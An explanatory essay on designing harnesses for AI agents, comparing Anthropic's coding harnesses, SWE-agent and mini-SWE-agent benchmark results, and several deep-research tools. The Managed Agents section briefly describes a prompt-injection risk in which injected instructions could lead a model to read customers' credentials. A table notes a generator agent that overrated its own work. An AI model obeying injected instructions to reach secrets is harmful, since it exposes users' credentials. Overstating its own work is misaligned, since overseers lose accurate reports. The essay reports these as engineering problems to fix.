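Anthropic's later posts about long tasks are better evidence than its general advice, because its engineers name the parts they removed and the models involved. In November 2025 the company described a harness for coding projects too large for one context window. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem* reported that one agent set up the project and a second made progress in separate sessions, leaving files to inform the next session.

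Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model in that harness, tended to wrap up work too early as it neared what it treated as its context limit. Anthropic's engineers called this "context anxiety". Compaction didn't fix it well enough, because the same agent carried on with a shortened history. The engineers instead had the harness clear the context and start a new agent with a handover file.

In March 2026, Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic described the next version in *Harness design for long-running application development*. Claude Opus 4.5 had largely lost the habit, so he dropped the resets and ran each agent in one continuous session. He also added structure by dividing the work among three agents. A planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. A generator built one feature at a time, in stages he called sprints, and an evaluator clicked through the running application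 to look for faults. Before each sprint, the generator and evaluator agreed on criteria for the finished feature, 27 of them in one case.

He asked this harness and a single agent, both running Opus 4.5, to build a program for making retro video games. The single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, and the harness took six hours and cost $200, according to *How Anthropic Builds AI Agents That Don't Fall Apart*, a summary of the post. In the single agent's version, the characters appeared on screen but didn't respond to the controls. The harness's version was playable, though one wall was too high to jump over.

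With the same model, the more structured system produced the better program. However, this was only one pair of runs, and Rajasekaran judged the results himself. The harness also cost over 20 times as much to run and worked from a much longer specification. Giving a single agent the same specification and budget would have been a fairer test of the structure.

The harness was slow and expensive, so he tried to simplify it. He first removed a lot at once, but the results got worse and he couldn't tell which of the missing parts had mattered. He then removed one part at a time, and Anthropic released Opus 4.6 while he was doing this.

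| Part | Problem it addressed | What Rajasekaran did |
|---|---|---|
| Context resets | Sonnet 4.5 finished early as its context filled | Dropped them with Opus 4.5 |
| Sprints | The model needed the work in smaller pieces to stay coherent | Dropped them with Opus 4.6 |
| Evaluator | The generator overrated its own work and left bugs | Kept it with Opus 4.6, but moved it from every sprint to the end of the build |
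| Planner | The generator started building at once and included fewer features | Kept it with Opus 4.6 |

Rajasekaran used the simpler harness to build a browser program for composing music. The run took about four hours and cost $124, and the generator worked coherently for more than two hours without sprints. The evaluator still found serious gaps. It first found that users couldn't move clips along the timeline, and in the next round that the record button still captured no sound. Rajasekaran concluded that an evaluator is worth its cost only when a task is beyond what the model does reliably alone.

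Comparing the games program with the music program doesn't isolate the effect of removing the sprints, because the model and the task also changed. His part-by-part trials are more relevant, but he reports his own judgements of them rather than scores. He expected harnesses to remain as models improved, with some parts becoming unnecessary and room opening up for new ones.

Anthropic turned this experience into general advice in *Agent Harness Design* in April 2026. Lance Martin told developers to keep asking "what can I stop doing?" and called the old context resets "dead weight". He warned that such leftovers can hold a model back, but did not compare scores with and without the resets.

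Martin did publish figures for other changes, measured on BrowseComp, a test of web research. Opus 4.6's accuracy rose from 45.3% to 61.6% when it could write code to filter tool results before they entered its context. This let the model make a decision the harness used to make, but it also required a new tool for running code. Compaction, a part of the harness, became more useful with newer models. With it, Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% however large its token budget was, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84% in the same setup. A developer who had tested compaction only on Sonnet 4.5 might have decided it was useless and removed it.

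Anthropic also advises keeping some decisions in code. A general shell tool gives the harness only a line of text, whatever the command does, while a dedicated tool gives it named arguments that it can check, show to the user or record. Martin recommends dedicated tools for actions that are hard to reverse, so that the harness can ask the user to confirm them. This partly reconciles Anthropic's preference for shell commands with Goyal's preference for narrow tools, since the choice can depend on how much damage an action could do.

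Anthropic added far more code when it built Managed Agents, a paid service that runs agents for customers. The service launched on 8 April 2026 with the slogan "get to production 10x faster". *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that Anthropic's engineers first put the loop, the session's history and the model's working files in one container, an isolated computing environment. If the container failed, the session was lost. Code written by the model also ran alongside customers' passwords and access tokens, so an attacker who slipped instructions into the model's context could have made the model read those credentials.

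The engineers moved the loop and the history out of the container and put the credentials where the model's code couldn't reach them. The service now starts a container only when the model needs one. The median wait for the first token fell by about 60%, and the 95th-percentile wait by more than 90%. These are the firmest measurements in the three companies' accounts of rebuilding a system, but the speedup came from starting containers later, and the model had no more control over its steps than before. Anthropic also has a financial interest in its advice to strip harnesses down, because a team that moves to Managed Agents can delete much of its own harness but then pays Anthropic to run a larger one.

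## From SWE-agent to mini-SWE-agent

Researchers at Princeton and Stanford have published test scores for a similar simplification, whereas Rajasekaran judged his harnesses by trying out the programs they built and Amazon reported only how quickly its teams could develop agents. In 2024 the researchers built SWE-agent, a coding agent with its own commands for searching, reading and editing files. In July 2025 they released mini-SWE-agent, whose only tool is a shell. Both agents are open source and work on public tasks, so other people have since run them with newer models.

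### SWE-bench and its subsets

The tasks come from SWE-bench, a benchmark that members of the same team released in 2023. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how it works. Each problem is a GitHub issue, such as a bug report, that developers have already resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the issue's text and the project's code from before the fix, and has to change the code. Hidden tests then check the change. Some fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed, while others pass both before and after, to confirm that the rest of the project still works. The agent solves a problem only if every test passes. This is harder than the shop example because the agent can't run the tests that decide the outcome.

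The full benchmark has 2,294 problems. Running an agent on all of them is expensive, so researchers also use SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 self-contained bug fixes. Some of the original problems were unfair because the issue was too vague or the tests rejected correct fixes. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems, with three people checking each one, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Django, a library for building websites, accounts for 231 of the 500, according to Willison's *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (2026). 455 of the 500 problems are rated at an hour or less in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a leaderboard run by an independent testing company.

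### SWE-agent's special commands

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) found that models had trouble with an ordinary Linux shell. They explored projects inefficiently, using long chains of commands to change folders, list files and print their contents, and their searches sometimes returned many irrelevant lines. The shell had no simple command for changing a few lines of a file, and it gave no warning when an edit broke the file. The team therefore designed a set of commands and replies suited to a model rather than a person, which it called an agent-computer interface.

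| Job | Commands | What the harness did |
|---|---|---|
| Searching | `find_file`, `search_file`, `search_dir` | Summarised the matches, or asked for a narrower search if there were more than 50 |
| Reading | `open`, `goto`, `scroll_up`, `scroll_down` | Showed at most 100 numbered lines at a time |
| Editing | `edit` | Replaced a range of lines and showed the result, or discarded the edit if a checker found an error |

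The harness also trimmed the context by reducing each result before the last five to a single line. It notified the model when a command succeeded without printing anything. The model could still use ordinary shell commands. SWE-agent was already a model loop, since the model alternated between thoughts and commands, as in ReAct.

With GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent solved 286 of the 2,294 problems, or 12.47%. The previous best was 3.8%, from a system that retrieved relevant files and asked a model for a fix in a single step. To measure what the interface contributed, the team ran GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench Lite with only a shell. With a worked demonstration in both agents' prompts, SWE-agent solved 54 of the 300 problems (18.0%) and the shell-only agent solved 33 (11.0%). Yang and colleagues' headline gain of 10.7 percentage points is larger because it compares SWE-agent with a shell-only agent that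 had no demonstration.

The team then changed one part of the interface at a time. Removing the `edit` command cut the score from 18.0% to 10.3%. Removing the search commands cut it only to 15.7%. Replacing them with a tool that showed matches one by one was worse than having no search tool, at 12.0%, because the model tended to page through every match until it used up its budget or context window. Showing whole files instead of 100 lines gave 12.7%, and keeping the full history gave 15.0%. With 300 problems in the test, the drop from removing search is only seven problems and could easily be chance, which is much less likely for the drop of 23 from removing `edit`.

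### Agentless, a workflow that beat the agents

Later in 2024, Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, questioned whether a model should choose its own steps at all. They argued that models of the time were easily confused by the number of possible actions and were poor at discounting misleading results, so errors compounded. Runs of 30 or 40 turns were also hard to debug. Their alternative was a workflow in three phases:

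1. **Localisation.** The model sees the project's file names and ranks the files most likely to need changes, and a similarity search adds others. It then sees an outline of those files and picks out classes and functions. Finally, it reads their code and chooses where to edit.
2. **Repair.** The model writes several candidate fixes for those places.
3. **Validation.** The model writes several tests meant to reproduce the issue, and the program runs them on the original code to choose one. It then uses that test and the project's existing tests to rank the candidates, and submits the best.

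This is an elaborate version of the repair workflow in the shop example. It reduces that workflow's main weakness because localisation starts from several files, which are much more likely to include `prices.py`.

Agentless solved 96 of the 300 Lite problems, or 32%, at an average cost of $0.70. No open-source agent had scored higher at the time. OpenAI later used Agentless to demonstrate the coding ability of GPT-4o and its o1 models.

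Agentless's fixed order of steps may not fully explain its lead over SWE-agent, which scored 18.0%. Agentless could generate several patches and use tests to choose among them, while SWE-agent submitted a single attempt. A loop that could also choose among several attempts might have closed some of the gap. Still, a developer choosing between the two in 2024 had good reason to pick Agentless, which was cheaper and more accurate.

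### A hundred lines and a shell

The SWE-agent team announced its smaller agent in July 2025 in SWE-bench's *Show HN* (2025), a post on Hacker News. The team wrote that building agents in 2024 had been "all about working around tons of silly behavior". Models would repeat the same failed command, or act as if a command that printed nothing had never run. They also got the spacing wrong in their edits, which matters in Python because indentation is part of the syntax. Parts of SWE-agent, such as the checked editor and the message about empty output, compensated for these errors. Model companies had since invested heavily in training models to act as agents, and the team wanted to know how simple an agent could be and still score close to the best.

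Gulati's *Notes on mini-swe-agent* reproduces the main loop and a complete run. In condensed form, the first version works like this:

```
messages = [system_prompt, task_prompt]
while True:
    check_limits(cost, steps)
    reply = call_model(messages)
    messages.append(reply)
    commands = find_shell_commands(reply)
    if len(commands) != 1:
        messages.append("Give exactly one command.")
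        continue
    output = run_in_new_process(commands[0])
    if output.startswith(FINISH_LINE):
        stop(output)
    messages.append(output)
```

The model writes its command as ordinary text in a marked block, and the program extracts it. To finish, the model runs a command that prints an agreed line. The program adds every reply and result to the end of the history and has no code to shorten or rearrange it, so a developer who reads the history sees exactly what the model saw.

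mini-SWE-agent runs each command in a new process, whereas most earlier agents kept one shell open for the whole task. According to its *FAQ*, an open shell caused persistent trouble because the program couldn't reliably detect when a command had finished, and a bad command could kill the shell. With separate processes, a change of folder doesn't carry over to the next command, so the model has to include it each time. The developers report that Claude models often do this without being asked.

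In the shop example, the two agents might correct the discount as follows, assuming the faulty value is on line 2:

```
# SWE-agent
open prices.py
edit 2:2
    return 0.10
end_of_edit

# mini-SWE-agent
nl -ba prices.py
sed -i 's/return 10/return 0.10/' prices.py
```

SWE-agent would check the new line and display the edited file. `nl` and `sed` are standard Linux commands, and `sed` prints nothing when an edit succeeds. The model has to treat empty output as normal and view the file again to check the edit.

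Some of the old structure moved into the prompt, which contains example commands for showing numbered lines and replacing text. It also includes a recommended workflow: read the relevant files, write a script that reproduces the issue, edit the code, run the script again, test unusual cases and submit. Agentless enforced a similar order in code, but here the model can depart from it. In Gulati's example, the task was to test a conjecture about number sequences. In four commands, the model listed the files, searched them for existing code, wrote and ran a program that checked every starting number up to a million, and submitted. It skipped the steps for reproducing an issue and testing unusual cases.

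The 100 lines cover only the central part of the program. The team said the code for running commands and other necessities adds about another 100, and Willison put the whole package at about 9,000 lines in February 2026.

The move from SWE-agent to mini-SWE-agent was mainly a cut in tools, one of the four kinds of replacement. The team also dropped SWE-agent's history processing and much of its configuration. The model chose the steps in both systems. Replacing Agentless with mini-SWE-agent would have given the model control over the order of steps, but different teams built those two systems.

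SWE-agent also remains in use. The project's PyPI page, *Mini SWE Agent*, recommends mini-SWE-agent by default and SWE-agent for experiments with different tools or ways of processing history. The FAQ also recommends SWE-agent for developers who need particular tools or want to configure an agent without changing its code.

### How much the special tools were worth

With Claude Sonnet 4, mini-SWE-agent solved 65% of SWE-benchVerified. The team compared this with about 70% for more elaborate agents. Anthropic had also reported roughly 70% with its own unpublished harness, but that higher score may not reflect a more complicated design. Anthropic's harness for an earlier Claude model had only a shell and a file editor.

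SWE-agent's own score with Sonnet 4 is more useful for this comparison. *Confucius Code Agent* (2025), a paper about a competing harness, lists it as 66.6%. Together with the 2024 results, that gives a two-by-two comparison, shown here with the additional result on the full benchmark:

| Model | Problems | SWE-agent's special tools | Plain shell | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Full benchmark (2,294) | 12.5% | Missing | Unknown |
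| GPT-4 Turbo | Lite (300) | 18.0% | 11.0% | 7.0 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Verified (500) | 66.6% | 65% | 1.6 points |

With GPT-4 Turbo, the special tools raised the number of solved problems by 64%. With Sonnet 4, they raised it by 2% to 3%, or about eight problems. Switching models made a far larger difference than switching tools, even allowing for Sonnet 4's easier problem set. Sonnet 4 with a plain shell scored more than three times as high as GPT-4 Turbo with the full interface.

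The rows aren't strictly comparable because the problem sets and the agents differ. The shell-only agent of 2024 was an older program that kept its shell open, and the team released version 1.0 of SWE-agent in March 2025, according to SWE-bench's timeline. *Confucius Code Agent* also lists OpenHands, another open-source agent, at 72.8% with Sonnet 4, nearly eight points above mini-SWE-agent. A different harness could therefore still help a good deal, even if SWE-agent's own tools no longer did.

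A cleaner comparison comes from the developers of Qwen, Alibaba's family of models. For the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), they ran both agents themselves with seven models, allowing up to 300 turns per problem. They used Verified and also SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. The results for four of the models show how much the value of the tools varied:

| Model | Verified, SWE-agent | Verified, mini | Pro, SWE-agent | Pro, mini |
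|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.2% | 77.8% | 51.6% | 50.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.0% | 68.4% | 50.5% | 43.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.2% | 67.2% | 46.0% | 32.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 70.6% | 71.1% | 42.7% | 38.7% |

SWE-agent's special tools made almost no difference for Opus 4.5, the strongest model, on SWE-bench Verified and little difference on SWE-bench Pro. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 3 points from them on Verified and nearly 14 on Pro. Averaged over the seven models, SWE-agent led by about 3 points on Verified and 5.5 on Pro. The Qwen team had no obvious stake in which agent did better.

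The result for Sonnet 4.5 is odd because it's newer than Sonnet 4 but seems to have gained much more from the tools. The test settings may partly explain this, since other runs of mini-SWE-agent with Sonnet 4.5 on the same 500 problems scored higher. Vals AI got 70.0%, and one of the agent's developers, posting as klieret (2025), reported 70.6%. The leaderboard that Willison reproduced lists 72.8%, with the model set to reason at length. Against that last figure, SWE-agent's lead would shrink from 7.6 points to about 3. Differences of a few points between separately run tests are therefore weak evidence about tools, including the 1.6-point difference for Sonnet 4.

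The SWE-agent team concluded that much of the old interface "is not needed at all to build a useful agent". The scores support this claim, but most of the models in the Qwen tests still did better with the special tools than with a plain shell, especially on longer tasks.

bloop's *Scoring 71% on SWE-bench Verified in half the steps* suggests a middle course. This coding team tried giving Sonnet 4 extra tools, including a debugger, but got its best result after removing them. It kept two tools that Anthropic had trained the model to use, a shell and a text editor, and scored 71%. That is six points above mini-SWE-agent with the same model. bloop ran its own harness, with a limit of 70 steps, so the editor may not account for the whole difference.

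### Newer models and a worn-out benchmark

The team now uses mini-SWE-agent mainly to compare models. On its bash-only leaderboard, named after a common Linux shell, every model runs in the same loop. According to SWE-bench, the main leaderboard mixes simple loops with much more elaborate systems, which makes it hard to tell how good the models are. Vals AI was still using SWE-agent with its full set of tools in June 2025, but later adopted mini-SWE-agent for its own leaderboard.

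Scores with the same loop rose with each generation of models. In August 2025, SWE-bench (2025) reported that GPT-5 had matched Sonnet 4 at a lower cost. Gemini 3 Pro later reached 74%, and Opus 4.5 topped the February 2026 leaderboard with 76.8%. By September 2026, Vals AI reported 97.0% for Claude Opus 5, 96.4% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The lowest score in the same table was 7.8%, for Command A. All the models used the same loop and tool, so almost all of that range must come from the models.

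The agent itself changed during this period. Version 2 uses the models' built-in tool calling instead of extracting commands from text. This reverses one of the original simplifications, although the version 2 page on PyPI still includes the claim that the agent doesn't need tool calling. Version 2 also no longer sets the temperature, which controls how random a model's replies are. According to SWE-bench, results from versions 1 and 2 are not necessarily comparable.

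Vals AI also ran two of the models in their makers' own coding products. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% with mini-SWE-agent and 85.8% with Claude Code. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% with mini-SWE-agent and 76.4% with Codex. But mini-SWE-agent cost two to three times as much per problem and took about four times as long, so the extra code in the products may do more to save time and money than to improve accuracy.

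By then, a high score on Verified had become a much less reliable measure of coding ability. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, after auditing 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently and finding serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions. OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of some problems, which meant the models had seen those problems in training.

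OpenAI's percentage means that about 82 of the 500 problems are faulty. An agent that solved all the problems except these would score about 84%. Opus 5 scored 97%, so it must have solved at least 67 of the faulty ones, either by recalling the original fixes or by guessing requirements that the issues didn't state. OpenAI had already seen GPT-5.2 recall an unstated parameter from a project's release notes.

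Memorised solutions also affect the comparison between tools, even when both agents run the same model and neither has an unfair advantage. A model that has memorised which file to change has less need for search commands, so Verified may understate how much those commands help on unfamiliar code. The larger differences on SWE-bench Pro fit this explanation, since OpenAI found far less sign of memorised solutions there, but they could equally come from the Pro tasks being longer.

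## Research-report tools rebuilt with less fixed structure

A research-report tool takes a question, searches the web, reads what it finds and writes a long report with citations. A software repair can be checked with tests, but a question such as how three AI companies approach safety has no single correct report. This makes it harder to plan the steps in advance and to tell whether a redesign has helped. Several developers have nevertheless described removing fixed steps from such tools. The most detailed account, from July 2025, is by Lance Martin, who was then working at LangChain on Open Deep Research, an open-source tool. He later wrote Anthropic's advice on harnesses.

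### Three versions of Open Deep Research

In 2023 Martin ran into the same unreliable tool calls and small context windows that led other developers to write workflows. He released his own in late 2024, which in outline did this:

```
sections = call_model("List the report's sections.", request)
for section in sections, all at once:
    drafts[section] = research_and_write(section)
report = join(drafts)
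```

The code divided every request into sections. Martin had the sections written in parallel for speed, and avoided tool calls for reliability. If a user asked for a comparison of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on AI safety, the workflow might produce a section on each company, each written without reference to the other two. Martin found that the reports were sometimes disjointed, and that dividing the request into sections didn't suit every question.

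Models soon became better at calling tools, and developers were adopting the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to outside tools and data. Martin's workflow could use neither improvement, so he replaced it with a group of agents that called tools and planned the research themselves. But each agent still wrote its own section, and the reports were still disjointed. Martin saw this as a failure to remove all the old structure.

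His third version had the agents do only the research and left the writing to a single model call at the end. LangChain's *Open Deep Research* (2025) describes the design, which amounts to three fixed phases with loops inside the middle one:

```
brief  = write_brief(ask_user_to_clarify(request))
notes  = supervisor_loop(brief)
report = call_model("Write the report.", brief, notes)
```

The supervisor is a model that decides whether to divide the question, gives each subtopic to a sub-agent, and sends out more sub-agents if it finds gaps. Each sub-agent runs a model loop with search tools. It then condenses its findings in one more model call, so the supervisor doesn't have to process raw web pages and failed searches.

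Martin describes the whole sequence as removing structure. That is accurate for the research, where the model now chooses the steps, but the code still requires a writing step and now always puts it last. The reports probably became more coherent because one call received all the findings, which is a benefit of merging agents. But that call can't search for anything missing from the findings, a limitation Bailiss had noted in graphs.

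The code also limits the research. The package page for LangChain's *Open Deep Research* lists defaults of five sub-agents at a time, three rounds of supervision and five rounds of tool calls per sub-agent. The package also includes both earlier designs. According to the page, the old workflow writes sections one by one after the user approves a plan. Martin describes a version that wrote them in parallel, so the code apparently changed after that version.

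Martin also kept the LangGraph framework for features such as saving a run's progress, but used only its low-level parts, which he could easily rearrange. LangChain had an interest in showing that developers could loosen a workflow without leaving its library.

LangChain found that a single model loop, though simpler still, did worse on questions with several subtopics. In the AI safety comparison, a single agent searched for all three companies at once and received the results as one long text, so material about OpenAI's training methods was still in its context when it chose its next query about DeepMind. It also made fewer searches on each company before stopping. LangChain published no scores for this comparison.

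Cost was another problem. In Chroma's interview *Lance Martin on the Current State of Agents* (2026), Martin said that when he first turned the workflow into an agent and let it search freely, a run cost about $3 and used hundreds of thousands of tokens. The condensed notes and separate sub-agents in the final version help contain that cost, so the looser design made this new structure necessary.

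### What a score of 43.5 means

Martin reports that the final version scored 43.5 on DeepResearch Bench, which put it in the top ten. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark, which has 100 research tasks written by experts in 22 fields, half in English and half in Chinese. It separately grades the quality of each report and checks its citations.

To grade quality, a model called the judge draws up criteria for each task under four headings: comprehensiveness, depth, following instructions and readability. It then scores the new report and a reference report on every criterion. If the new report earns *t* points in total and the reference earns *r*, the final score is

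score = 100 × *t* / (*t* + *r*)

A report as good as the reference therefore scores 50 out of 100. Google's Gemini Deep Research wrote the references in April 2025. Open Deep Research's score of 43.5 means the judge gave its reports about 77% as many points as Gemini's.

| System | Quality score | Citations supported by their source |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 48.9 | 81% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 47.0 | 78% |
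| Open Deep Research | 43.5 | Not given by Martin |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 42.3 | 90% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with web search | 40.7 | 94% |
| GPT-4.1 with web search | 33.5 | 88% |

All the figures except Martin's come from Du and colleagues. A score of 43.5 was good for a small open-source project. But Martin gives no score for either earlier version, so the benchmark can't show whether the redesign improved the score, or by how much.

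He also doesn't name the models behind the score. The package's default models are all versions of GPT-4.1. If his team used them, Open Deep Research scored ten points more than GPT-4.1 with OpenAI's ordinary web search. That would be evidence that a well-designed harness helps, but not that a less structured one helps more. With only a search tool, Claude 3.7 Sonnet came within three points of Open Deep Research, and Du and colleagues suggest that it did well because it could search over several turns.

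The quality scores are reasonably trustworthy for ranking systems. When the team asked experts to compare pairs of reports, the judge model's choices matched theirs 71% of the time, slightly more often than the experts agreed with one another (68%). The team ran this check only on Chinese tasks, with reports from four systems. The judge was a Gemini model comparing other systems' reports with Gemini's own, so the scores might favour Gemini's style.

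*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) argues that grading only the finished report is a poor measure of how well a system searches and reasons. This matters for Martin's redesign, which changed the research process as well as the writing. Comparisons over time are also becoming harder, because the maintainers of *DeepResearch Bench* announced in April 2026 that they would have to replace the judge model, which Google was retiring. The references have lasted longer, and *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (September 2026) still used the April 2025 set.

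### The bitter lesson

Martin explains his redesign through Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay that agent developers, including the makers of the web agent Browser Use, often cite. Sutton reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers kept building their own knowledge of a subject into their programs, which helped at first but later held the programs back. As computing power became much cheaper, simpler methods that could use more of it performed better. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search rather than on human ideas about chess. Go programs succeeded in a similar way 20 years later, and they also learned by playing against themselves.

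Hyung Won Chung, then a researcher at OpenAI, drew a practical rule from the essay in a lecture for the course *Stanford CS25*. He said researchers should add the structure they need for the computing power and data they have, then remove it when they have more. In his view, researchers are good at adding structure because it leads to published papers, but removing it brings little reward. He also warned against removing too much too soon, because a very general method may not work at all until much more computing power is available.

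Chung's examples come from the architecture of language models. The original transformer, the design behind today's models, had separate parameters for its input and output. That made sense in 2017, when a typical task was translating English into German. Chung argued that it makes much less sense for a general model, which should combine what it has learned from both languages. Many later models use the same parameters for input and output.

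Martin's structure was in the code that called the model. Deleting that code doesn't train the model or give it more data, so it can help only if the model has already learned to do what the code did, or if the code was hindering the model. Sutton was writing about search and learning as research methods, and his examples have clear winners over decades, whereas Martin changed one tool over several months and published one score.

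The essay still gives developers a good reason to expect that code written to work around a model's weaknesses will become unnecessary, and to make that code easy to remove. But it doesn't show when a particular step is no longer needed. Rajasekaran had to find that out by removing parts one at a time.

Atharva Raykar, in *Artisanal shims for the bitter lesson age*, applies Sutton's bitter lesson to products built on language models, though he acknowledges that Sutton doesn't consider these models the best example of it. He suggests keeping code for problems that better training may not solve. Context windows haven't improved as dependably as reasoning, so sub-agents and compaction may remain useful. Retries and reliable execution also need ordinary programming. His advice fits Open Deep Research, which kept sub-agents and condensed notes after giving the model control of the research.

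### OpenAI's case for training on the whole task

OpenAI's Deep Research fits Sutton's argument more closely, because OpenAI trained the model to do the research. Isa Fulford and Josh Tobin, who led the product, described the training three weeks after launch in *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview from early 2025. OpenAI started with o3, one of its reasoning models, gave it a browser and a tool for running Python, and trained it on difficult browsing tasks with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes. The model learned its own strategies for searching and for changing direction when it found something unexpected on a page.

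At a startup, Tobin's team had built agents as graphs with models at some of the nodes. He said graphs were quick to prototype but soon failed in real use because developers couldn't anticipate every situation. He also argued that a model at a node has to make a decision it was never trained to make. For example, it might have to judge whether a set of sources is sufficient when its training covered only similar questions. Training on the whole task rewards the model for decisions that lead to a good report.

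This argument is about training as much as control. A developer who deletes a workflow graph but keeps the same general-purpose model gets the flexibility Tobin describes without the specialised training, so the benefit depends on how much the model has already been trained on similar work. Model companies have since trained their general models heavily to use tools, so the gap between general and specially trained models may be smaller than it was in early 2025.

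Fulford said that a graph makes a lot of sense for a specific, predictable workflow. Tobin would put firm rules in code, such as keeping a model away from a particular database. They also deliberately added a step to their product in which the model asks the user questions before it starts, because users rarely give enough detail in their first message.

Both speakers were promoting a new product, and OpenAI sells access to the models that would replace its customers' graphs. Neither gave scores for a graph built on the same model. OpenAI Deep Research scored 3.5 points higher than Open Deep Research on DeepResearch Bench, but the systems may have used different models as well as different designs, so the gap doesn't measure the value of end-to-end training.

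### Burleigh moves a procedure from code into a prompt

Tyler Burleigh, a research scientist, describes in *Build Capabilities, Not Factories* (2026) how he built a tool for academic research, modeled on Open Deep Research but larger, and then abandoned it. He wanted the tool to find papers in Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, and rank them by measures such as citation counts. It also had to check each claim in its report against the cited source.

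Burleigh's first system clarified the question, searched, summarised, combined the findings and validated the report in fixed phases. When he found a weakness, he added a stage, setting or rule, and the system grew to more than 10,000 lines of Python with dozens of settings. He tested it on a topic he had studied as a graduate student, the psychology of the uncanny valley (the unease people feel at almost-human figures). The report was "pretty good, but not great", and a dozen or more rounds of changes barely improved it.

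Over a weekend in March 2026 he rebuilt the tool as a *skill* for Claude Code, meaning a set of instructions and tools that Claude Code can load for a particular kind of job. He gave it four command-line tools:

| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| `search` | Queries different search services |
| `state` | Records sources, findings and gaps in a database |
| `download` | Fetches papers and converts them to text |
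| `enrich` | Looks up publication details |

A prompt of about 500 lines describes how to do the research. It tells the model to state its assumptions, try several search services, save full texts, follow citations from important papers and note contradictions. Before writing, the model should check whether its sources cover the question. Burleigh tries to explain the reason for each step. For instance, the prompt can explain that citations lead to related work that keyword searches miss, instead of ordering the model to follow them.

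So most of the procedure remained, but as prose instructions. As with the numbered instructions that OpenAI recommends, the model can adapt the procedure but can also skip a step, including the validation that the old program always ran. The comparison of code size also somewhat overstates the reduction, since Claude Code supplies the loop and other code that Burleigh would otherwise have had to write.

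LangChain has moved in the same direction. Its current guide, *Build a deep research agent*, puts a six-step research workflow in the prompt for an agent built with Deep Agents. The prompt includes instructions to use at most three sub-agents at once, to stop after three rounds of delegation if the agent hasn't found adequate sources, and to reread the original request before finishing. Open Deep Research set its limits on sub-agents and rounds in the program's configuration, while the guide's example relies on the model to follow similar limits written in the prompt.

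Burleigh ran both systems on the same questions and judged the new reports as good as the old ones, if not better. He also found the new system far easier to understand and change. He says he did no formal evaluation. He knows about the uncanny valley, which makes him a good judge of the report on that subject, but he knew which system had produced each report and had just spent a weekend working on the new one. He doesn't say which models the old system used, so a better model could explain part of any improvement.

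He attributes the change to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which came out in late 2025. Before then, he says, a model lost track during research tasks of ten or more steps, and the fixed pipeline was the right design. But he began the pipeline towards the end of 2025, had a version modelled on LangChain's by February, and spent several more weeks adding to it. Much of the pipeline therefore came after the models that he says made it unnecessary, and he might have been able to build the simpler tool from the start.

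Burleigh would still choose a pipeline for smaller, cheaper models that skip steps or lose track of what they have tried. He would also use one when a user needs a good-enough answer in 30 seconds, because a program can send all its searches at once, while an agent stops to decide what to look for next. As a compromise, a strong model can direct the research and give routine jobs, such as summarising search results, to cheaper models.

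### TinyFish removes its planner, then its sub-agents

TinyFish, which sells web automation tools, removed some of its system's structure and then moved some of the model's work into code. Its first research tool had a separate planner, a model call that turned the user's question into smaller questions and search queries. Another model, the orchestrator, carried out the plan. Manav Mehta writes in *Lessons from Building a Deep Research System* that this design failed when users asked follow-up questions.

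For example, a user might read a report on a company's market position and then ask the tool to focus only on pricing risks in Southeast Asia. The orchestrator had the whole conversation and interpreted the request correctly, but the planner started afresh each time from a summary and often widened the research to the whole market again. Passing the planner more information didn't solve the problem, so Mehta's team moved the planning to the orchestrator. The planner in Rajasekaran's coding harness had a simpler task because it ran only once, before the building began.

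The team then gave each search query its own sub-agent, which searched, sorted the results, read pages and extracted evidence. This was slow and expensive, and the orchestrator had to merge their output. Mehta concluded that these steps followed a fixed order and didn't need an agent to direct them. His team replaced the sub-agents with tools that run the steps in code and return ranked sources and extracted claims. The orchestrator then only planned and decided what to investigate next.

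Sub-agents are easier to justify when they have decisions to make, which explains part of the apparent conflict between TinyFish's experience and LangChain's. LangChain gave each sub-agent a whole subtopic, which takes several rounds of searching and some judgement about when to stop, whereas TinyFish had given each one a single query.

Mehta reports that moving the steps into code reduced delay and cost, but he gives no figures and doesn't name the model. TinyFish used a model to score its reports on qualities such as relevance and strength of evidence. It used these scores to evaluate later changes, including a new way of ranking sources to suit the question, but not the removal of the planner or the sub-agents.

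## Browser Use rewrites its web agent twice

While TinyFish moved routine steps out of its agents and into code, Browser Use, another web automation company, repeatedly moved work from its code to the model. Its software lets a model open pages, click, type and read, for jobs such as filling in forms or collecting prices. The company started its open-source library in late 2024. It dropped a third-party browser library in August 2025, reduced its agent to a loop in January 2026, and in April 2026 let the model edit part of the harness while it worked.

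### From Playwright to Chrome's own protocol

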